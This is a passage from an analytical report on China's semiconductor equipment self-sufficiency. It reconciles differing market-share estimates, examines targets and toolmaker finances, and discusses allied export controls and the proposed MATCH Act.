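The totals could hide a fall in China's purchases from foreign firms, because Chinese toolmakers supplied more of the equipment in 2025. If they had 15% of the home market in 2024 and 23% in 2025, purchases from foreign firms fell by about a tenth, from $42 billion to $38 billion. The 15% figure is an estimate for 2023, so the fall may have been smaller. Some stockpiling may also have continued because buyers feared more export controls. Factory building probably explains most of the level of spending, and stockpiling explains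 part of its timing, especially the peak in 2024.

### Four figures for self-sufficiency

The self-sufficiency rate is the part of a country's equipment purchases that its own firms supply:

*self-sufficiency rate = domestic firms' equipment sales at home ÷ all equipment purchases in the country*

| Source | Year | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2023 | 9.6% | Value of purchases by all customers operating in China |
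| Bernstein | 2023 | 15% | Chinese toolmakers' share of the domestic market |
| JW Insights | 2025 | 23% | Value of new equipment bought by Chinese companies |
| JW Insights | 2025 | 35% | Tools installed in Chinese fabs |

CSIS calculated the first figure and quotes the second from Bernstein, an equity research firm. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports both figures from JW Insights, a Chinese research firm that covers the chip industry. The 35% figure is up from 25% a year earlier. South Korean toolmakers have about 20% of their home market by the same measure.

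The two JW Insights figures are compatible if foreign machines cost more on average. Suppose Chinese fabs install 100 tools in a year, 35 of them Chinese at $2 million each and 65 foreign at $3.6 million each. The Chinese tools cost $70 million and the foreign ones $234 million, so Chinese toolmakers supply 35% of the machines but receive 23% of the spending. An average foreign price 1.8 times the Chinese one is therefore enough to explain the gap. That ratio is easy to believe, since the imports include lithography scanners, which are expensive.

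The example assumes that "installed" means installed during the year. 이 describes the 35% as a share of the equipment already in the fabs, which is hard to reconcile with a ten-point rise in one year. If Chinese fabs had 1,000 machines at the end of 2024, 250 of them Chinese, they would have to add 154 machines in 2025, all Chinese, to reach 35%. If only half of the new machines were Chinese, the fabs would have to add 667.

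China's 2025 purchases came to 43% of what it had spent in the previous three years, and fabs keep their machines for much longer than that, so the purchases were a smaller share of its installed base. Even if the installed base grew by 43%, about 58% of the new machines would have to be Chinese for the Chinese share of all installed machines to reach 35%. For those new machines to make up only 23% of spending, the average foreign tool would need to cost more than four times as much as the average Chinese one. Retiring old foreign machines would lower the required share slightly, but the 35% is most likely a share of the year's installations. Wang's 35%, published a day after 이's article, is probably the same estimate.

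The 23% also covers only purchases by Chinese companies, while the CSIS figure covers every customer operating in China, including the fabs that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own there. Leaving out foreign-owned fabs raises the rate if they buy a smaller share of their tools from Chinese toolmakers. If those fabs made a tenth of all purchases and bought nothing from Chinese toolmakers, a rate of 23% for Chinese companies would mean a rate of about 21% for the country. Some of the apparent jump from 9.6% to 23% therefore comes from changing the source and the definition. Bernstein's 15% may be a better starting point, but it also comes from a different firm than the 23%.

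### From world share to self-sufficiency

If Chinese toolmakers sell almost nothing abroad, two familiar shares are enough to calculate the rate:

*self-sufficiency rate = China's supplier share ÷ China's buyer share*

Dividing Chinese toolmakers' share of world sales by China's share as a buyer gives their sales as a percentage of China's purchases, because both shares have world sales as their denominator. For 2023, dividing CSIS's supplier share of 3.2% by a buyer share of about 33% gives CSIS's figure of 9.6%. The buyer share calculated from SEMI's billings for that year is 34%, so the two sources agree well.

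Newer claims can be checked by running the formula backwards. A self-sufficiency rate of 23% and a buyer share of 37% in 2025 imply that Chinese firms had about 8.4% of the world market, or $11.3 billion. CSET's shares by type of tool put the ceiling for wafer fab equipment only slightly higher, at just under 10%. The 23% rate is therefore possible but looks somewhat high for China as a whole, as one would expect if it excludes foreign-owned fabs.

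The rate also rises when foreign purchases fall. If the rate was 23% in 2025, Chinese fabs spent about $38 billion on foreign equipment that year. If that spending had been a quarter lower and Chinese toolmakers had sold the same amount, the rate would have been 28%. Stockpiling of foreign tools held the rate down in 2023 and 2024, so part of any later rise may only reflect the end of that buying.

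China's world share and its self-sufficiency can move in opposite directions. Most of the eight large Chinese toolmakers that 이 lists grew by 13.8% to 69% in the first half of 2026. A firm at the bottom of that range gained share in China, where purchases rose by 6%, but lost share in the world market, which grew by 19%.

### The tools that Chinese fabs replace first

Dividing Dohmen and Feldgoise's world shares for 2025 by China's overall buyer share gives a rough rate for each type of tool.

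| Tool | China's world share, 2025 | Implied self-sufficiency rate |
|---|---|---|
| CMP | 12.6% | 35% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | 28% |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 27% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | under 1% |

The calculation assumes that China buys 37% of each type of tool, which can't be exactly right. China buys no EUV scanners, for instance, so its share of lithography purchases may well be lower. Still, the ranking of tool types agrees with JW Insights, which finds etching and deposition gaining and lithography still low. The result for etching and cleaning fits the 37% that 芯智讯 reported for etching alone, since Chinese firms have been weaker in cleaning.

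Deposition is catching up fastest. The same calculation gives 17% for 2024, so its rate rose by about ten percentage points in a year, compared with about seven for etching and cleaning. These rates include deposition tools used to make simpler products such as sensors.

### Targets and purchasing rules

China set targets for its own toolmakers well before the recent export controls. The September 2015 technical roadmap for the Made in China 2025 industrial plan included the five targets that CSIS lists.

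| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% domestic process equipment for 90–32 nanometre chips | Before 2020 | Almost certainly missed |
| 50% domestic 90-nanometre lithography machines | Before 2020 | Missed |
| 30% domestic process equipment for 20–14 nanometre chips | Before 2025 | Probably missed |
| Domestic production of immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 | Missed; production began in July 2026 |
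| Domestic production of EUV machines | Before 2030 | Prototype only |

The third result is the least certain because no published rate covers that generation of chips alone. But the average for all chips was at most 15% in 2023 and 23% in 2025, and CSIS found that Chinese tools went almost exclusively into older production lines. The roadmap's targets, as CSIS translates them, could refer to either the number of machines or their value in money. By number of machines, the 35% for 2025 would exceed a 30% target. Bernstein concluded in September 2024 that China would probably beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials.

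Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment when they add capacity. The rule was unpublished, and officials could relax it for advanced lines where Chinese tools were unavailable. Counting the 50% by machines or by spending gives different results. At the prices in the example above, a fab that bought half of its machines from Chinese firms would spend only 36% of its equipment budget on them.

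Some chipmakers started replacing foreign suppliers without such a rule. YMTC, a leading Chinese memory chipmaker, began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time, according to a Nikkei Asia report that CSIS cites.

### Discounts, profits and order books

Naura's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, fell from 41.4% to 39.4% in the first nine months of 2026. According to Yicai's *半导体设备企业三季报* (2026), the company blamed discounts it gave large customers to gain market share, costlier parts, and new products still in trials, but did not say how much each contributed. Such discounts may account for some of the gap between the 35% and the 23%.

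AMEC's margin, by contrast, rose by 2.6 percentage points to 39.7% in the first half of the year. Chinese firms therefore do not win orders only by cutting prices, at least in etching, where AMEC is strongest.

Net profits are a poor guide to how well these companies compete. AMEC's net profit more than tripled in the first nine months of 2026, but its gains on shareholdings in other companies rose from 349 million yuan to 1.94 billion yuan, and it made another 953 million yuan by selling part of its stake in Piotech. Piotech's own profit more than quadrupled, helped by similar gains, although its third-quarter revenue grew by less than 2%. Third-quarter profit at ACM Shanghai, which makes cleaning tools, fell by 86%, mainly because its investment gains were smaller. State support also makes profits harder to interpret. CSIS puts government support for Naura at $1.3 billion in 2021 alone.

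Order books suggest that sales will keep growing. ACM Shanghai had 17.1 billion yuan of unfilled orders in late September 2026, 88% more than a year earlier. AMEC had over 18 billion yuan in the first half of the year and was scheduling deliveries into the first half of 2027. Revenue lags well behind orders. Piotech usually delivers a machine three to six months after the order, and customers in the industry then take three to 24 months to test and accept it, so a toolmaker's revenue share in 2026 can reflect orders from as early as 2023 or 2024.

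This lag may help explain Naura's weak third quarter, when its revenue grew by only 1.3% while the world market grew by 45%. Naura also reported that shortages of some materials were putting deliveries at risk. Over nine months its revenue rose by 15%, to 31.5 billion yuan, while world equipment sales rose by about 28% in dollars.

### Missing toolmakers and foreign parts

The self-sufficiency rate is probably too low in one respect, because it leaves out the machines Huawei makes for its own use. There is no reliable estimate of their value, but if they were worth $2 billion in 2025, adding them to both the numerator and the denominator would raise the rate from 23% to 26%.

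In another respect, the rate overstates China's independence, because it credits the whole price of a machine to the country of the firm that sells it, even if some of the parts are foreign. US firms could generally sell critical components to Chinese toolmakers until October 2022, and CSIS notes that losing legal access to these components has caused difficulties for the toolmakers. A fab that replaces an American etcher with a Chinese one may still depend on imported parts.

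## Whether market share gives leverage through export controls

A large supplier share gives a country power over a buyer only if the tool is also a chokepoint, meaning that advanced chipmaking needs it, few countries supply it, and a buyer cut off from it cannot soon replace it. Andre Barbe and Will Hunt make a similar argument in a 2022 brief for CSET, supporting controls on advanced tools because a handful of American, Japanese and Dutch firms dominate production and the technology is too complex for competitors to copy easily.

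Japan's dominance in wafer handlers gives it little leverage because buyers could easily replace the machines. The market for machines that inspect EUV masks is much smaller, but a defect in a mask can spoil every chip printed from it. Japan's Lasertec has long been the only seller of tools that check patterned masks with EUV light. Even so, withholding these tools from China would achieve little today because Chinese fabs have no EUV scanners that could use the masks.

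The case for export controls depends on five claims: making advanced chips requires this equipment, a few allied countries supply it, those countries will act together, China can't replace it in time, and the gain is worth more than the sales that suppliers lose.

### What older machines can still make

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but Chinese chipmakers have made advanced chips without one. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), they expose wafers several times on DUV machines, which lets Huawei produce its Ascend AI chips. They bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and IO+ reports that more than 300 DUV machines are now running in Chinese fabs.

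A ban on EUV makes advanced chipmaking more expensive but doesn't stop it. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each exposure leaves 99% of the chips intact. About 90% of the chips survive with one exposure per layer, but only about 67% survive with four. Real defect rates vary, but the losses compound, and every extra exposure also takes up time on the scanner and the etching tools.

Supporters of controls reply that the DUV machines come from allied firms too. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain", as IO+ reports. On this view, the most important market share is in immersion scanners, where ASML and Nikon hold the whole market in the older data. But stopping new sales would leave the 300 machines in place, so the dispute has shifted to who may repair them.

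### A fab needs every tool

Chinese firms now supply about a tenth of the world's etching, cleaning and deposition tools. These tools are little help to a fab without a lithography scanner, because each wafer has to go through every step. China's weakest tool category therefore limits which chips it can make without foreign equipment, and its average share across all tools doesn't show that limit.

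Export controls on a tool work only if every capable supplier stops selling it. Immersion scanners come from two firms, one Dutch and one Japanese. American firms have 59% of the dry etching market, but if they alone stopped selling to China, it could still buy from Tokyo Electron and Chinese toolmakers. The large American share of total equipment revenue therefore gives the United States much less leverage without Dutch and Japanese cooperation. The United States does have indirect leverage over ASML, because ASML's light sources come from San Diego.

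### Allied controls from 2019 to 2025

The United States restricted few tool exports to China before 2019. Lam Research has said the last restriction on its technology ended in 2015. In 2018, toolmakers applied for only seven export licences for China and received them all, according to CSET.

In July 2019, American officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for an EUV machine ordered by SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, according to a Reuters report that CSIS cites. In December 2020, the United States put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of restricted foreign organisations. The listing blocked only items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below, so SMIC could still buy tools that also work for older chips.

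The October 2022 rules went much further, with some covering all of China instead of named companies. They also restricted the help American citizens could give advanced Chinese fabs. Japan and the Netherlands then tightened their own rules, and the Dutch began limiting some DUV exports in 2023. The United States restricted two more of ASML's immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, on its own that year. The Dutch government extended its licensing to them in September 2024, the South China Morning Post reported.

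Fortune (2024) reported in April 2024 that the US was also pressing the Dutch to stop servicing machines already in China. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, complained to Congress that other countries were "backfilling", or selling what American firms could not. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that he threatened unilateral action.

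The allies have acted together, but the Netherlands and Japan have adopted controls later than the United States, and their controls have been narrower. Delay weakens export controls on durable machines because buyers who expect the controls can order early.

### The MATCH Act

A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026 to end this lag. According to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), its sponsors want to stop Chinese firms from using subsidiaries and front companies to get around restrictions, and to stop allies from selling tools and services that American firms may not sell.

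The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would work as follows:

- Within 60 days, US agencies list the equipment to control. The test is whether any "country of concern", a group that includes China, makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. The list must include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance.
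- Allies have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. The agencies can extend this once, by up to 90 days.
- If an ally doesn't comply, the United States applies its own controls to that country's exports. Any controlled American content at all, even a single part, is enough to bring a foreign machine under them.
- At facilities the bill covers, including those of SMIC and Huawei, the controls also block servicing. This means repairs, software updates, training and even remote advice.

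The law would exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run, and it would expire after five years. The listing test is close to the definition of a chokepoint, since it depends on whether China can replace the tool rather than on the size of the allied market share.

ASML and Tokyo Electron couldn't simply ignore such a rule. Their machines depend on American technology, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the United States could cut off their access to it, fine them or seize assets. Barbe and Hunt warned in 2022 that such controls work in the short run but give foreign firms a reason to design American technology out of their products. There are already signs of this. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers were requiring toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains and ship from outside the United States.

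The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argues that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster.

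By contrast, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Critics of the bill say that a service ban could also help Chinese rivals, because Chinese engineers would have less to lose by taking their scanners apart and copying them.

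The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In June its House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a softer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give allies 240 days, plus a possible 60 more, and replace outright denial of licences with a presumption of denial.

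Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 8 December 2026. The act was tied to the defence bill, which Congress hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against it.

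Either version would leave time for stockpiling. The original bill allows at most 240 days. At its 2025 rate of spending, China would buy about $32 billion of equipment of all kinds in that time, though the bill would cover only part of it. The drafters anticipated stockpiling and required officials who want to extend the deadline to report what they have done to prevent it.

### How long replacement takes

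A leading position can disappear within a decade, as it did in lithography. Two American firms, Perkin-Elmer and GCA, dominated the market in the late 1970s. GCA introduced the first commercial stepper, a machine that exposes the wafer one small area at a time, in 1978. Nikon had its own stepper by 1980, and Nikon and Canon overtook the American firms during the 1980s. Perkin-Elmer sold its lithography business in 1990, and GCA closed in 1993.

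American toolmakers recovered, but mostly outside lithography. Applied Materials became the world's largest toolmaker in 1992, and American firms had 44% of fab tool revenue in 2019, very little of it from lithography. The next change of leader in lithography took longer, as ASML started in 1984 and became the largest supplier only in 2002.

Neither case is a close match for China's. Nikon and Canon were already expert lens makers, and all three firms, including ASML, could buy parts and sell machines abroad. Chinese firms have lost legal access to many American parts, and an immersion scanner is far more complex than a 1980 stepper. But Chinese firms have generous state support and customers who fear losing their foreign suppliers. They have also gained from theft of trade secrets. According to CSIS, the Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that a former ASML employee who stole trade secrets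 had gone to work for Huawei.

China's first immersion scanners went into production in July 2026, about a year and a half after the deadline in its 2015 roadmap. Their maker, Aishengna, plans to make 20 in 2027. At that rate, it would take 15 years to match the roughly 300 DUV machines now in Chinese fabs. If output doubled every year after 2027, it would take until 2030, but Aishengna would have to make 160 machines that year, more immersion scanners than ASML sold in 2024.

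China still has only a prototype EUV machine, and ASML's experience suggests that going from a prototype to reliable production takes a long time. ASML shipped its first prototype EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019. A Chinese team, however, has the advantage of knowing that the design works.

Whether China can replace the restricted tools in time depends on what the export controls are for. The controls will probably constrain its production of advanced chips for several more years, which may be enough if the aim is to keep a lead in AI during that period. They are much less likely to keep China out of advanced lithography permanently.

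### What suppliers lose

China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to a POLITICO report that Stanciuc cites. IO+ puts the share at about a fifth, without naming a year. The lower figure may be for 2026, when ASML's sales elsewhere grew quickly. Estimates that count only servicing say the MATCH Act would cost the company $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. The estimate rises to $9 billion if all Chinese sales are at risk.

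Opponents of controls argue that this money pays for research that keeps allied firms ahead. If a toolmaker keeps spending 15% of its revenue on research, losing $9 billion of sales would cut its research budget by $1.35 billion.

The reply is that most of the sales would move elsewhere. If chipmakers can't build an advanced fab in China, they will build it in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States to meet the same demand for chips, and that fab will need tools too. Dassen told investors in July 2024 that ASML forecasts its sales from world demand for wafers and that the country where they are made "doesn't matter". His later warning about Chinese rivals concerns long-run competition, so it doesn't contradict this.

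His 2024 point holds up well now. ASML expects demand for EUV and immersion machines to exceed its capacity in 2027, so it could probably sell a scanner meant for China to someone else. Finding new buyers would be harder in a downturn. It would also be harder for tools that make older chips, because chipmakers outside China are wary of investing in those.

China could also retaliate by restricting exports of critical raw materials. IO+ reports that under Chinese decrees from 2026, a foreign company risks severe penalties if it breaks a contract because of another country's sanctions. A Dutch firm that stopped repairing Chinese customers' scanners because the US ordered it to might therefore break Chinese rules. These harms can't be compared directly with the benefit of the controls, because nobody can reliably estimate the monetary value of China having fewer advanced chips.

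### Do controls speed up China's replacement of foreign tools?

Chinese fabs that can't get advanced foreign tools because of export controls have more reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers and develop new machines with them. CSET's July 2025 analysis concludes that this "almost certainly" added to the demand behind the toolmakers' growth.

Gregory Allen argues in CSIS's November 2024 study that China's push for self-sufficiency began before the US controls. China made self-sufficiency in chip technology a goal in 2006 and set targets for equipment in 2015. The United States imposed its first major chip restrictions of the recent period, on the telecoms firm ZTE, in April 2018. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers was growing very fast before the controls and has grown somewhat more slowly since 2021. Allen also notes that China came to dominate equipment for making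 solar cells, which the United States never restricted.

Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies want domestic tools more. But wanting them isn't enough, and he thinks the effect of the controls changed over time. The 2018 to 2020 controls alarmed China but still let its toolmakers buy American parts and advice. The 2022 and 2023 controls took away much of that help, which may explain the slower growth in research spending. Allen suggests stockpiling as another explanation, because Chinese fabs rushing to buy foreign machines had less need for domestic ones.

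Some of the market share data support CSET's view. China's share of CMP tools jumped from 1.5% to almost 11% in 2023, just after the October 2022 controls. China's growth as a buyer can't explain much of this, because it would have raised the share only to about 2% if Chinese toolmakers had kept the same share of their home market. Piotech also made nearly all of its gains in chemical vapour deposition in 2023 and 2024.

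But the timing doesn't prove that controls were the cause. Hwatsing may have had a better CMP machine ready by 2023, and state funding was also rising over these years. Comparing tools doesn't isolate the effect of controls either. Lithography has faced some of the tightest controls and China has gained almost nothing there, but lithography machines are also the hardest tools to make. China's largest gain was in testers for simple chips, where low technical barriers are a more likely explanation than export controls.

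The data can't show how fast Chinese toolmakers would have grown without controls. The controls probably won them customers, especially after 2022, but also made it harder for them to get the parts and expertise needed to build better machines. The first effect appears in sales figures sooner than the second, because sales figures don't include tools that a firm failed to develop.
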